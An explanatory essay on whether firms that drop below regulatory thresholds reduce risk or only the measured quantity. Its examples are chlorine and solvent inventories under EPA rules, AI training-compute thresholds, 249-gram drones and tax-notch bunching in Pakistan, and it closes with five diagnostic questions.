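# When staying below a regulatory threshold lowers risk and when it only hides it

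## Thresholds, the quantities they measure and the risks they stand for

A regulatory threshold is a number above which a rule's duties apply. Governments set thresholds for the amount of a chemical on a site, a bank's assets, the pollution a factory emits in a year and, since 2023, the computation used to train an AI model. A firm can stay below a threshold by reducing the risk or by reducing only the measured quantity, and it avoids the duties either way.

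Suppose two firms have each halved the quantity that their regulator measures, and both are now just below a threshold. The first is a water-treatment works that has cut its stock of chlorine, a toxic gas, from 4,800 pounds to 2,400. The US rules against accidental chemical releases, set out in eCFR's *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions* (1994), impose duties on sites with more than 2,500 pounds of chlorine, so the works is no longer subject to them. The second firm develops AI models. Its last model took 1.8 × 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, and its new one took 9 × 10^24 because the firm's engineers found a better training method. The European Union's threshold for such models is 10^25 operations, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology. The largest possible chlorine leak is now half what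 it was, but the new AI model can do everything the old one could, including harmful things.

Regulators need a cheap first test to decide which firms a safety rule covers, because estimating the chance and size of an accident at every firm would be expensive. Safety rules also leave much of that work to the firms they cover. A US plant above its chemical threshold, for example, has to work out, among other things, how far its worst release would reach. Measuring a weight or a count takes little judgement, and a firm can check its own position before it builds anything. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* makes the same case for counting training operations, which developers can estimate before training starts and regulators can verify afterwards. Training at the leading edge costs millions of dollars, so a high threshold excludes small companies and universities without a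 written exemption. A low threshold would not exclude them. Only two models had passed 10^23 operations in 2017, but more than 200 had by the time of the article. The article recommends using the threshold as a filter that picks out models for a closer look, and continuing to update it.

### Metric, hazard, safeguards and risk

Telling the two firms apart requires four terms. The *metric* is the quantity the regulator compares with the threshold, here pounds of chlorine or the number of training operations. The *hazard* is the harm that could result if things go wrong, ignoring any safeguards. *Safeguards* are the inspections, plans, capital or tests that a rule requires above its threshold. *Risk* is the hazard weighted by its probability with the safeguards in place.

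Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, explained the difference between hazard and risk with an ocean. The ocean is a hazard to anyone who wants to cross it. In a rowboat the risk is great, on the liner Queen Elizabeth it is small, and the water is the same in both cases. They wrote the relation as

risk = hazard / safeguards

which is better read as a reminder than as a formula to calculate with. It does bring out that more safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes without ever making it zero. It also brings out an awkward feature of thresholds. When a firm drops below the line, the rule's safeguards become optional at the same moment as the metric falls, so the top and the bottom of the fraction may both shrink. If both halve, the risk is where it was.

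People often use "hazard" for the dangerous thing itself, and TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a current textbook page, includes dangerous substances in its definition of the word. A more exact definition helps when comparing two stocks of the same gas. Kaplan and Garrick list every scenario s in which something could go wrong, together with the damage x it would do. The hazard is the set of pairs (s, x), and the risk is the set of triplets (s, p, x), where p is the probability of each scenario. An inspection or an alarm mainly lowers the probabilities, while removing half of the chlorine from the site reduces the damage.

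Multiplying each p by its x and adding the results gives a single figure, the expected harm. *Definitions and Terminology* traces this idea to a paper that De Moivre wrote for the Royal Society in 1711. Kaplan and Garrick disliked the single figure because it treats a rare disaster and a frequent minor accident as the same thing. Their objection is fair, and it matters here because many thresholds exist to guard against rare disasters. If a plant replaces one large tank with ten small ones in separate buildings, the expected harm may hardly change while the worst case becomes much less severe. The expected harm is usually enough to judge whether risk went up or down, provided that someone also looks at the worst case.

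A threshold restricts a metric in order to control a risk. The metric is connected to the risk through the hazard, and the strength of that connection varies by field. The US chemical list sets a separate quantity for each substance (500 pounds for phosgene, 2,500 for chlorine, 20,000 for chloroform), which roughly reflects how much harm a given weight of each can do. A pound of chlorine will be as poisonous next year as it is today, but engineers keep finding ways to get more out of each operation used to train an AI model.

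### What goes into training an AI model

A *FLOP* is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. *Training compute* is the number of FLOP a developer uses to train a model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares it to the distance a car has travelled, as opposed to its speed.

In *pre-training*, the developer runs the model through a large and varied body of data, adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers until they hold general knowledge. *Post-training* is the later work of sharpening the model, for instance by training it further on examples of one task or on people's ratings of its answers. The same article reports that many of the available post-training enhancements improve a model as much as five times the training compute would, and some as much as twenty times, while using far less compute. *International AI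 Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a survey of the evidence that governments commissioned, finds that gains in capability increasingly come from post-training. A law blog post, barnoldlaw's *AI Safety* (2026), reproduces the passage.

There is no agreed standard for what "training compute" includes. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, whereas the EU's law also counts fine-tuning and other work meant to improve the model before release. Two people could therefore honestly disagree about whether the same model crosses a threshold.

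A developer can reach a given capability with fewer operations by improving algorithmic efficiency or by distillation. *Algorithmic efficiency* is the capability gained per unit of training compute, and *effective compute* is training compute multiplied by that efficiency. The invented AI firm doubled its efficiency and halved its compute, so its effective compute stayed the same. In *distillation*, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. The student gains abilities that someone has already used compute to develop in the teacher.

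### Why firms gather just below a line

Thresholds also change what firms do, because the duties apply all at once. A plant with exactly 2,500 pounds of chlorine in a process has none of the programme's duties for it, but one more pound triggers them. Economists call such a jump a *notch*. *Buenas notches* (Slemrod, 2013) defines a tax notch as a case where a small change in behaviour causes a sudden change in the tax owed. At a *kink*, the rate on the next dollar changes, but the total bill does not jump.

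Suppose a rule applies to any warehouse storing more than 100 tonnes of a solvent, and complying costs $60,000 a year. A warehouse earns $5,000 a year on each tonne, up to the amount its customers want to store.

| Tonnes that customers want to store | Earnings if the warehouse takes it all | Earnings if it stops at 100 tonnes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 105 | $465,000 | $500,000 |
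| 112 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 150 | $690,000 | $500,000 |

Twelve extra tonnes, at $5,000 each, cover the $60,000 cost of the duties. A warehouse with demand for 101 to 111 tonnes therefore does better by turning customers away and staying at 100, while one with demand for 150 goes over 100 and pays for the duties. Suppose there are five warehouses for each whole number of tonnes. The 55 with demand between 101 and 111 join the five already at 100. A plot of the warehouses by size would then show 60 at exactly 100 tonnes, none from 101 to 111, and the usual five at each size from 112 up. Economists call this spike *bunching*.

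Economists have looked for this pattern mostly in tax records. Saez (2010), in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, searched US tax returns for it at kinks, where the incentive is weak. He found a clear cluster, made up solely of self-employed people, at the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a subsidy for low earners. He found another cluster where income tax starts, and none at any other kink. He showed that a simple model of tax evasion can account for the cluster at the credit. This explanation is plausible because self-employed people largely report their own income, while employers report everyone else's.

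Notches create a stronger incentive. *Behavioral Responses to Notches* (Kleven and Waseem, 2012), a working paper that became *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities* (2013), used the records of every personal income tax filer in Pakistan. Each tax bracket's rate applied to a person's whole income, so earning one rupee over a cutoff raised the tax on all of it. As in the stretch from 101 to 111 tonnes, people just above a cutoff would have been better off below it, because they would have had both more money and more free time by earning less. Kleven and Waseem found large spikes in the number of self-employed people just below every cutoff and gaps just above it. Wage earners showed the same pattern, but smaller. When a 2008 reform in effect removed the notches for wage earners, their spikes and gaps disappeared, which is good evidence that the notches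 had caused them.

The gaps were never empty, however, because about 90 per cent of the wage earners in these ranges, and 50 to 80 per cent of the self-employed, did not move down, though doing so would have left them better off. Kleven and Waseem attribute this to frictions such as inattention and the cost of changing one's hours. They estimate that without frictions the bunching would have been ten times larger for wage earners and two to five times larger for the self-employed. A small spike, or none, is therefore weak evidence that a line has no effect. The method also needs many observations near the line, because the analyst has to estimate what a smooth distribution would have looked like without it, so it can be used with a national tax register but not with an industry of a few dozen firms.

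Kleven and Waseem could partly determine what wage earners had changed to get under the line by comparing the income they declared with the wages third parties reported for them. About two-thirds of the response was real, and about a third was a change in reporting. Another notch gave people a reason to relabel their income. Pakistan taxed people more heavily if over half of their income came from self-employment, and an unusual number of taxpayers had a share just under half.

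Firms can also respond to a threshold by changing only the figures they report. A chapter of Waseem's doctoral thesis, *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment*, examines Pakistani companies that owed either 35 per cent of their profits or 0.5 per cent of their turnover, whichever was higher. The two bills are equal when reported profit is 1.43 per cent of turnover. Above that point, a company saves tax by overstating its costs. Below it, the tax depends only on turnover, so a company that had been overstating its costs has reason to stop, and its reported profit rises back towards 1.43 per cent. Large numbers of companies clustered at that point, but the cluster disappeared in 2008, when there was no turnover tax.

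Changes in production cannot plausibly explain the pile-up. By the chapter's calculation, output would have to change by some 133 per cent in response to a 1 per cent change in the share of extra revenue that a company keeps. Allowing for evasion gives plausible figures, and the chapter estimates that the turnover tax cut evasion by 60 to 70 per cent of corporate income. In this case, the pile-up was a sign that companies were evading less tax while producing much the same as before.

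Bunching is good evidence that firms respond to a threshold, but it doesn't show whether the risk fell. The 55 warehouses in the example together gave up 330 tonnes of solvent and avoided the duties that would have applied to the rest of their stock. The plot of warehouse sizes would look the same whether customers stopped using that solvent, which would leave less to catch fire, or moved it to an unregistered yard next door, which would leave just as much with fewer inspections.

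## Five questions that separate a real reduction from a hidden risk

Sixty warehouses with exactly 100 tonnes of solvent look alike in a register. An inspector would have to find out what each owner changed to reach that amount and how the change affected the danger. Computer scientists study a related problem, in which people learn how a decision rule scores them and adjust to suit it. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025) surveys this research. Much of it treats every adjustment as an attempt to fool the rule, but some of it allows for real improvement. For example, a student who studies more becomes a better student, whereas switching schools for a better class ranking only games the admissions rule.

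### Improvement and gaming

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, express this difference in a formula. Their running example is a software company that screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Applicants who learn this contribute more. If contributing makes people better programmers, the company benefits. If better programmers only tend to contribute more, the extra contributions lengthen applicants' CVs without improving their skill. Contributions and skill are correlated in the company's records in both cases.

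Write x for a person's features, f for the rule that turns features into a score, and c(a; x) for what it costs that person to change the features by a. The person picks the change that makes f(x + a) − c(a; x) as large as possible, and Δ(x, f) denotes the features that result. Y is what the company cares about, here skill. The improvement that the rule brings about is

I(f) = E[ Y(X := Δ(x, f)) ] − E[ Y ]

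where E is the average over everyone. The sign ":=" marks an intervention. Somebody sets the features to their new values, and the model works out what Y would then be for a person who started at x. Subtracting the old average leaves the change in skill that the rule caused. Miller and colleagues speak of improvement if I(f) is above zero and of gaming otherwise, and a second version, I(f; x), gives the answer for a single person.

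The same definition applies to a firm facing a safety threshold, with lower hazard in place of higher skill.

It is tempting to conclude that a rule works if its metric causes the hazard and fails if the metric is only a symptom. Miller and colleagues give a counterexample, a chain of three quantities:

X := U₁, Y := X + U₂, Z := Y + U₃

The U's are independent random noise. One can read X as study, Y as knowledge and Z as an exam mark. The rule scores people by Z alone, and Z is a symptom, since altering a mark leaves knowledge where it was. Raising X by s and Z by t costs a person

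½ (C₁₁s² + 2C₁₂st + C₂₂t²)

where the constants satisfy C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂² = 1. The person wants t minus this cost to be as large as possible. Setting both derivatives to zero gives C₁₁s + C₁₂t = 0 and C₁₂s + C₂₂t = 1, so s = −C₁₂ and t = C₁₁. Knowledge moves one for one with study, and therefore I(f) = −C₁₂. Three sets of constants show what this means.

| C₁₁ | C₁₂ | C₂₂ | Change in study | Change in mark | Improvement I(f) |
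| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

With the constants in the top row, raising the mark by one point without studying costs 1, while raising study and mark together costs ½, so people study even though the rule does not mention it. With the constants in the bottom row, the lowest-cost way to gain a point is to study less, and knowledge falls. Only the costs differ between the rows, while the rule and the causal chain stay the same.

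Yan, Gupta and Lipton (2023) reach the same point in *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction*, using a simpler measure of effort, the sum of the squares of a person's changes. In their chain, each unit of the outcome raises the symptom by α. The best response then divides the changes between cause and symptom in the ratio α to 1. If α is 10, about 99 per cent of the effort goes into the cause. If α is 0.1, about 1 per cent does. Their example is recommendation letters. A letter is an effect of an applicant's research ability, and applicants can hardly rewrite their own letters, so the most efficient way to get a better one may be to do better research.

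The cheapest way to cut a metric therefore matters as much as whether the metric causes the hazard. Even when it does, a rule can fail if the cheapest way to cut the metric raises another cause of the hazard.

Regulators seldom know these costs and arrows beforehand. Miller and colleagues prove that any reliable method for finding rules that produce improvement would also reveal the direction of the arrows in the causal graph, which records alone generally cannot establish. They add that the task therefore requires causal inference but is not impossible. Yan and colleagues show that an institution can learn these directions by repeatedly changing its rule and watching how people respond. A safety regulator can rarely change its rule that many times, but a single reform can be informative, as Pakistan's 2008 tax change was.

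Knowing the causes helps most when the stakes are high. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) proves that a rule using only causal features can classify everyone correctly once people have a strong enough incentive to respond to it, and that it stays correct as the incentive grows. The proof assumes that hidden factors affect the outcome only within a limited range. If a rule also uses non-causal features, people can put their effort into those instead.

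### A cut in one input and a rise in another

Let M be the metric a safety threshold uses, and let A be all the other inputs to the hazard, such as speed, concentration or flammability. The hazard is a function of both, h(M, A), but the threshold limits only M.

Suppose the 100-tonne rule counts tonnes of any solvent, and the hazard is the energy a warehouse fire would release. A warehouse holds 120 tonnes of a solvent that releases 30 gigajoules per tonne when it burns, or 3,600 gigajoules in all. If the owner cuts the stock to 90 tonnes, the hazard drops to 2,700 gigajoules. If the owner also switches to a solvent that releases 40 gigajoules per tonne, the hazard is 3,600 gigajoules again. The register shows 90 tonnes in both cases.

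When the hazard is M times A, A has to double to offset a halving of M. But a firm slightly over a threshold needs only a small cut in M to get below it, and a small rise in A offsets that cut. The cuts made by firms that bunch just under a threshold are therefore the easiest to offset, sometimes by accident.

This is a case of *Goodhart's law*. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote about monetary policy that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the rewording and Marilyn Strathern with spreading it.

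The law covers several different failures. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four:

- Regressional: the metric is an imperfect guide, so choosing by it also chooses its errors. Every inexact metric has this fault.
- Extremal: the link between metric and goal held for ordinary cases and breaks down at unusual values.
- Causal: somebody intervenes in a way that cuts the link, like a teacher who changes the marks and leaves the learning alone.
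- Adversarial: other people with their own aims respond to the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant cite the (doubtful) story of British officials in India who paid for dead cobras, whereupon people bred cobras.

The warehouse with the hotter solvent combines two of their ideas. The metric leaves out one cause of the hazard, which they call an ignored additional cause, and the owner has a motive to make changes just to satisfy the rule. The extremal variant is a smaller worry for thresholds, because a firm only needs to get just below the line and has no reason to go further.

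A separate question is how bad the result can be. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls the law weak when pursuing the metric doesn't help the goal and strong when it harms the goal. Ninety tonnes at 40 gigajoules per tonne is the weak case. At 45 it would be the strong case, because the hazard would rise to 4,050 gigajoules. The paper proves that the outcome depends on how the gap between metric and goal is distributed. Harm is more likely when the gap is occasionally enormous, which should concern anyone whose threshold is meant to prevent rare disasters.

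### The five questions

Each way h(M, A) can stay high while M falls leads to a question to ask about a firm that has dropped below a regulatory threshold.

1. Does the metric cause the hazard? With A held fixed, cutting M should cut h. If M is only a symptom, everything depends on whether the cheapest way to reduce the symptom goes through the cause.
2. Can another input replace it? This asks what the firm could raise in A, and whether doing so is cheap or profitable in its own right. Owners may like the hotter solvent for reasons that have nothing to do with the rule, just as AI developers want better algorithms whether or not a law counts their training operations.
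3. Does the hazard move elsewhere? The function h describes one site, and the public lives with the sum over all of them. An owner who splits 120 tonnes between two yards has two sites below the line and the same total energy, though the worst single fire is smaller.
4. Does the cut last? A warehouse that holds 120 tonnes on 364 days and 90 on the day of the count averages 119.9 tonnes over the year.
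5. Which safeguards fall away? Without the rule's inspections and plans, a smaller hazard can still mean a larger risk.

The answers are matters of degree, since a firm may replace a third of what it cut or move half of it elsewhere. Answering the questions about cause, substitution, displacement and duration gives an estimate of how much hazard remains. The question about safeguards helps show how likely that hazard is to do harm.

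Checking whether the firm reported honestly comes before all five questions and cannot replace them. An auditor with the employers' figures could catch the Pakistani wage earners who had changed only what they declared. But an inspector who weighed the drums in the warehouse with 90 tonnes of hotter solvent would find 90 tonnes. The owner would have broken no law, and the possible fire would be as large as before. Better auditing catches misreported figures but does not help when an accurate figure no longer tracks the hazard. Miller and colleagues also use "gaming" without implying fraud. They define it by its effect on the outcome, and they note that the word carries a moral judgement that usually reflects the point of view of whoever runs the system.

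### Drones that weigh 249 grams

Drones make a good physical test because the metric is weight and the mechanics are simple. In 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked a task force of manufacturers, retailers, pilots' associations and others which small drones their owners should have to register. FAA's *Task Force Recommendations Final Report* (2015) proposed exempting any drone that weighs 250 grams or less at take-off, including anything it carries. The task force also considered speed and impact energy, but chose mass because owners would find it easy to understand and apply.

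They started from an estimate, which they traced to a British defence study, that an object hitting a person's head with 80 joules of energy has a 30 per cent chance of killing. A falling drone speeds up until the drag of the air equals its weight, that is, until mg = ½ρSCV². Here m is its mass, g the acceleration of gravity, V its speed, ρ the density of air (1.225 kilograms per cubic metre), S the area that it presents to the air (0.02 square metres) and C its drag coefficient (0.3). Putting that speed into the usual expression for energy, ½mV², gives

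impact energy = m²g / (ρSC)

For a 250-gram drone, this comes to 83 joules at 26 metres per second. The task force's figures, 78 joules at 25 metres per second, are close to these. The energy rises with the square of the mass because a heavier drone of the same shape also falls faster.

The task force then estimated deaths. It assumed that a drone fails once in 100 flight hours, over a city with 10,000 people per square mile (0.0039 per square metre), one in five of them outdoors and exposed:

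0.02 × 0.0039 × 0.2 × 0.3 / 100 = 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per flight hour

That is less than one death in 20 million hours. The multiplication is correct, but the inputs are rougher. The size of a person cancels out of the formula, which treats people as points and so understates the chance of a hit. Assuming a dense city overstates it, because the rules already forbade flights over bystanders.

The task force called the result reasonably acceptable because it lies between the level considered acceptable for airliners, about 10⁻⁹, and the actual rate for private and other general aviation, about 5 × 10⁻⁵. That range is so wide that a drone that had five times the area and killed everyone it hit would still fall well inside it, at 7.8 × 10⁻⁷. The estimate of deaths therefore gives little reason to choose 250 grams over another mass, and the choice rests almost entirely on the 80-joule figure. The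 legal-affairs site Lawfare pointed out at the time that the task force had given no calculations for any other mass. Some task force members thought the threshold too strict, others wanted no exemption at all, and some complained that they had too little time to examine the assumptions.

Manufacturers soon built drones just under the threshold. DJI, a large drone maker that had sat on the task force, launched the 249-gram Mavic Mini in 2019 and made a 199-gram version for Japan. The Drone Girl's *249 gram Mavic Mini* (2019) took this as a sign that the company was designing for each country's paperwork, since a drone that is harmless at 249 grams doesn't need to be 50 grams lighter. The inference about motive is sound, but it doesn't settle whether the hazard fell, because a weight cut made purely to escape a rule still counts as an improvement in Miller and colleagues' sense if it weakens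 the impact.

Mass does cause the hazard here, but how much a lighter drone reduces it depends on which drone it replaces. At the same shape, a 249-gram drone lands with 1.6 per cent less energy than one of 251 grams, and with about 75 per cent less than one of 500 grams. DJI writes that anyone who flies its small models instead of a heavier drone is flying more safely. That is right for customers who would otherwise have bought the heavier one, though the company has an interest in saying it. DJI also considers the 250-gram line far too cautious, and argued in 2017 for 2.2 kilograms.

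Substitution is possible because a drone can stay under 250 grams while its area S shrinks. A compact 249-gram drone with half the assumed area falls faster and reaches 166 joules at terminal speed, as much as a 352-gram drone of the original shape. Drones can also dive under power, and sharp propellers cut at any weight. Later US rules on flying over people address some of this. According to a rough summary on the site of Rupprecht Law, a law firm, the lightest category requires a weight under 250 grams and protection against cuts, and the next two cap impact energy at the equivalent of 11 and 25 foot-pounds (about 15 and 34 joules) from a solid object. An energy limit restricts the hazard more directly than a weight limit, but it can't be checked by weighing the drone.

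The risk also depends on where the drones fly. The task force counted only people on the ground and left out collisions with aircraft, for which it had no data. It also agreed that the FAA should not use 250 grams to set operating limits unless safety concerns required action. *Micro UAS Aviation Rulemaking Committee Report Released* (2016) describes how, within five months, a second committee made 250 grams the ceiling of its lowest category for flights over people. DJI says other countries adopted the figure in many of their own rules. A light drone is less dangerous to each person below it, but allowing it to fly over a crowd exposes more people. No source here measures whether this has increased the number of injuries.

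The weight reduction mostly lasts, since an airframe does not regain weight after the sale. But an owner who clips a heavier camera onto a 249-gram drone puts it over the limit, because the limit covers everything aboard.

The safeguards lost are modest. Under the task force's plan, registering means giving a name and street address, marking a number on the drone and acknowledging some safety information. DJI says it keeps geofencing, software that helps prevent accidental flights into sensitive places, on its small models, which it does by choice. An owner who picks a drone just under the threshold instead of a 500-gram one skips registration but cuts the impact energy by three-quarters. If the alternative was a 251-gram drone, the energy falls by less than 2 per cent, and the police lose the number that would have led them to the owner.

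## Chemical plants that hold smaller inventories

With chemical stocks, as with falling drones, the regulator measures something that causes the harm. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relies on this in its Risk Management Program, the accident-prevention rule that the water-treatment works escaped by cutting its chlorine to 2,400 pounds. The programme lists 77 toxic and 63 flammable substances, and it covered 11,740 sites in 2022, according to EPA's *Clean Air Act Risk Management Program Proposed Rule* (2022). Nearly 180 million people are inside the zones that the worst accidents could reach, according to *EPA Strengthens Chemical Disaster Safeguards*, an announcement by the campaign group Earthjustice.

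### How EPA turns pounds into a danger distance

Congress named some of the listed substances, including chlorine, ammonia and phosgene. EPA took most of the other toxic ones from an older list of extremely hazardous substances, choosing those that evaporate readily enough to form a cloud. It gave each toxic substance one of seven thresholds, with lower thresholds for substances that are more poisonous and get into the air more easily. The threshold for every flammable substance is 10,000 pounds.

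Thresholds are set in coarse steps. EPA's *Offsite Consequence Analysis* (2000), a guide for warehouses, gives a "toxic endpoint" for each substance. For many of them, this is the highest concentration that nearly everyone could breathe for an hour without serious or lasting harm. Sulphur dioxide and toluene diisocyanate, a liquid used to make plastic foam, have almost the same endpoint. In EPA's worst case, a 150-pound cylinder of sulphur dioxide empties at 15 pounds a minute, while a spilled 550-pound drum of the most common diisocyanate evaporates at 0.0018 pounds a minute. Yet the diisocyanate's threshold, 10,000 pounds, is only twice sulphur dioxide's. Cutting the stock of one substance is therefore a far better sign of a smaller hazard than replacing it with another that is equally far below its own threshold.

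EPA (2009) explains how an owner estimates the reach of the worst release. The owner takes the largest quantity held in any one vessel or pipe and, for a toxic gas, assumes that all of it escapes at ground level in ten minutes. A 2,500-pound tank of diborane, a very poisonous gas, would release 250 pounds a minute, or about 138 if it stood in a building that would survive the release. The owner also assumes stable air and a wind of 1.5 metres per second, conditions that disperse a cloud slowly. The *danger distance* is how far the cloud travels before it thins to the endpoint. The owner then estimates how many people live within that distance of the release.

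This calculation leaves out probability. The owner reports one scenario and its damage, which in Kaplan and Garrick's terms is part of the hazard, not the risk. EPA expects the distances to be too long in most cases, though very high temperatures or pressures could make a real release worse than the calculated one. Counting everyone inside the circle also overstates how many people one accident could harm, because the wind carries the cloud in only one direction.

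The programme's threshold applies to the total in a *process*, which includes all vessels that are connected or close enough together for one accident to involve them. But the danger distance depends on the largest single vessel. For epichlorohydrin, a toxic liquid with a threshold of 20,000 pounds, EPA's guide gives a danger distance of 0.2 miles for a 550-pound drum at a rural site and 0.1 miles for a 100-pound pail.

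| Stock of epichlorohydrin | Total pounds | Above the threshold? | Danger distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 37 drums | 20,350 | Yes | 0.2 miles |
| 36 drums | 19,800 | No | 0.2 miles |
| 1 drum | 550 | No | 0.2 miles |
| 204 pails | 20,400 | Yes | 0.1 miles |

A warehouse with 37 drums can leave the programme by sending one away, though its danger distance does not change. Moving the same stock into pails would halve that distance, but the warehouse would stay in the programme. The total still matters, because more drums make a leak more likely and a fire could burst several at once. EPA recommends that warehouses consider such multiple releases as an alternative scenario, not as the official worst case.

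The danger distance also shrinks more slowly than the quantity released. Going from drum to pail cuts the quantity by 82 per cent but the distance by only half. The circle's area falls to a quarter, so with 1,000 residents per square mile the number inside drops from about 126 to 31. The pail's distance is probably too long, because its release rate of 0.24 pounds a minute is below the lowest rate in EPA's table, 1 pound a minute. But distance generally shrinks more slowly than quantity because a cloud spreads sideways and upwards as it travels, so its concentration falls faster than in proportion to distance. If the concentration falls with the 1.5th power of distance, for example, halving the release leaves 63 per cent of the danger distance and 40 per cent of the area.

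A site below its threshold can still be very dangerous. EPA's guide puts the danger distance for one cylinder containing 50 pounds of diborane at 2.5 miles in open country. Diborane's threshold is 2,500 pounds, so a warehouse could hold 50 such cylinders without entering the programme.

When a site's stock falls below the threshold, the process is no longer covered. The owner then has six months to update the site's risk management plan or, if it was the only covered process, to deregister, according to EPA's *Updating RMP if substance no longer held in excess of threshold quantity*. Deregistration ends the programme's prevention duties as well as the paperwork. The programme also has a lighter tier, Program 1. According to the eCFR, a process qualifies if no homes, schools, workplaces or public parks lie within its danger distance, no accident there has hurt anyone off the site in the past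 five years, and the owner has coordinated emergency plans with local responders. A plant can reach this tier by using smaller vessels, even if its total stock stays the same. The Program 1 test reflects the hazard more directly than the threshold does, but it takes more work and applies only to sites already above the threshold.

### Kletz's principle

Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British chemical company ICI, made the best-known argument for holding smaller inventories. In a 1977 lecture called "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", he suggested removing hazards where feasible instead of relying on safety systems and procedures to manage them, according to AIChE (2012), a magazine article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers. The Chemical Engineer's *Trevor Kletz* traces the 1978 article that followed to an explosion at Flixborough in England.

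The Flixborough plant, which blew up in 1974, reacted cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, with oxygen. Kletz's *Inherently Safer Plants* explains why such plants contained so much cyclohexane. Only a little of it reacted on each pass, so the operators had to keep recirculating the rest. The liquid was hot and under pressure, so it turned to vapour and spray when it leaked. A better reaction would have wasted less energy and needed far less cyclohexane in the pipes.

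Ten years later, methyl isocyanate leaked from a pesticide plant at Bhopal in India. It was an *intermediate*, a chemical that the plant made and then used up in the next step, so storing it was convenient but not essential. According to Chemical Processing's *Fast Facts Podcast*, if the plant had used the chemical as it was made, the worst leak would have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe instead of a hundred tons from a tank. Kletz reports that many companies drastically cut their stocks of hazardous intermediates after Bhopal. Using a chemical within seconds of making it is a clear case of a real reduction in risk, because the chemical no longer has to be stored or transported.

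Kletz called this approach *inherently safer design*. A plant can use less of a hazardous material, replace it with a safer one, keep it in a less hazardous form, or remove the dangerous equipment altogether. In one of his examples, long thin tubes can sometimes replace big reaction vessels. In theory, a tube with a 5-centimetre bore can carry 20,000 tonnes a year. A hundred metres of it holds only about 200 litres, and closing a valve stops a leak. In another example, waterworks can control the acidity of drinking water with carbon dioxide instead of sulphuric acid, which is harmful if spilled. Excess carbon dioxide doesn't dissolve, so nobody can overdose the water.

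He also distinguished inherent safety from safeguards that work without anyone operating them. Somebody has to turn on a water spray, and its valve may stick. Fire insulation doesn't have to be turned on, but it can fall off, or workers can remove it for maintenance and forget to put it back. Using a non-flammable material instead removes the fire hazard, which permanently lowers the numerator of the fraction in the first section, however diligent the workers are. This is the best reason to think that a plant could be safer after leaving the programme, even without the programme's inspections and plans.

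Kletz's standard is much stricter than a legal threshold. He wanted plants to use so little of a hazardous material that it hardly matters if all of it leaks. A 50-pound cylinder of diborane fails that standard, though it holds only 2 per cent of the threshold quantity. Kletz called his ideas aims, not panaceas, and noted that replacement equipment brings its own hazards. One of his favourite inventions, a spinning machine that does the work of a distillation column, has more moving parts than the column. It could halve the cost of distillation equipment, but few companies had bought one, because managers doubted its reliability and the saving was too small a share of a whole project to justify the risk of delay. A threshold can help, because escaping its duties gives managers another reason to make changes they would otherwise put off.

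### What the counts of plans and sites can show

If owners had been making such changes, the danger zones in their plans should have shrunk. Orum (2022) counted 123 up-to-date plans with more than a million people in the danger zone in 2000 and 83 in 2019. The number with more than 100,000 people fell from 587 to 360. These counts fell by about a third and two-fifths while the US population grew by roughly a sixth, so population growth near these sites cannot explain the declines.

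The counts alone do not show that the plants became safer. A smaller zone in a plan could come from a smaller tank or from a new calculation for the same tank. EPA lets owners use its simple tables or a more complex model, and the complex models often give shorter distances. Owners also get a shorter distance if they classify a site as urban, with buildings and trees to break up the cloud, rather than rural. For a cylinder of sulphur dioxide, the distance is 0.3 miles in EPA's urban table and 0.7 in the rural one, which gives the rural circle more than five times the area. Owners may also factor in a building around the tank, or a written procedure that limits how full the tank gets. The procedure does reduce the inventory as long as people follow it, but a tank built for 4,800 pounds can still be filled to that amount.

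Plants that close or deregister also disappear from the count. Some will have eliminated the chemical, and others will have moved to just under the threshold, with almost the same danger as before. The change in a plant's records would show which. The eCFR requires owners to keep a description of the vessel and substance they chose as the worst case, with their assumptions and the reasons for them. An inspector could compare a site's old and new records to see whether the quantity had fallen or only the assumptions had changed. That comparison would be more useful than any national total, but it is possible only if the old records survive.

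Owners' calculations can also be wrong. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2015), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, checked a similar danger distance that sites reported to the Department of Homeland Security under a separate federal programme, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards. GAO recalculated the distance for a random sample and estimated that more than 2,700 of about 6,400 sites with a toxic-release threat, or 44 per cent, had misreported it. One site reported 0.9 miles when the correct figure was 2.4, so the true danger zone was about seven times as large in area. The department did not check the distances of sites that it had not classed as high-risk for a toxic release. Because these reports are a different set, the finding doesn't mean that 44 per cent of the plants Orum counted misreported their zones. But it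 is a good reason not to treat a decline in self-reported zones as a measured decline in danger.

The anti-terrorism programme gave owners another reason to cut stocks. It set a screening quantity for each of 322 chemicals. A site holding more than that quantity had to report to the department, which then decided whether the site was high-risk and had to meet security standards. There were about 3,500 high-risk sites in April 2013, about 2,900 in 2015 and about 3,200 in 2023. These totals cannot show how many sites left the group because they had become less dangerous. Sites that left by reducing their stocks would have lowered the number, but a change in how officials ranked sites could also have done so, and in 2013 GAO had criticised the ranking for leaving out some elements of risk.

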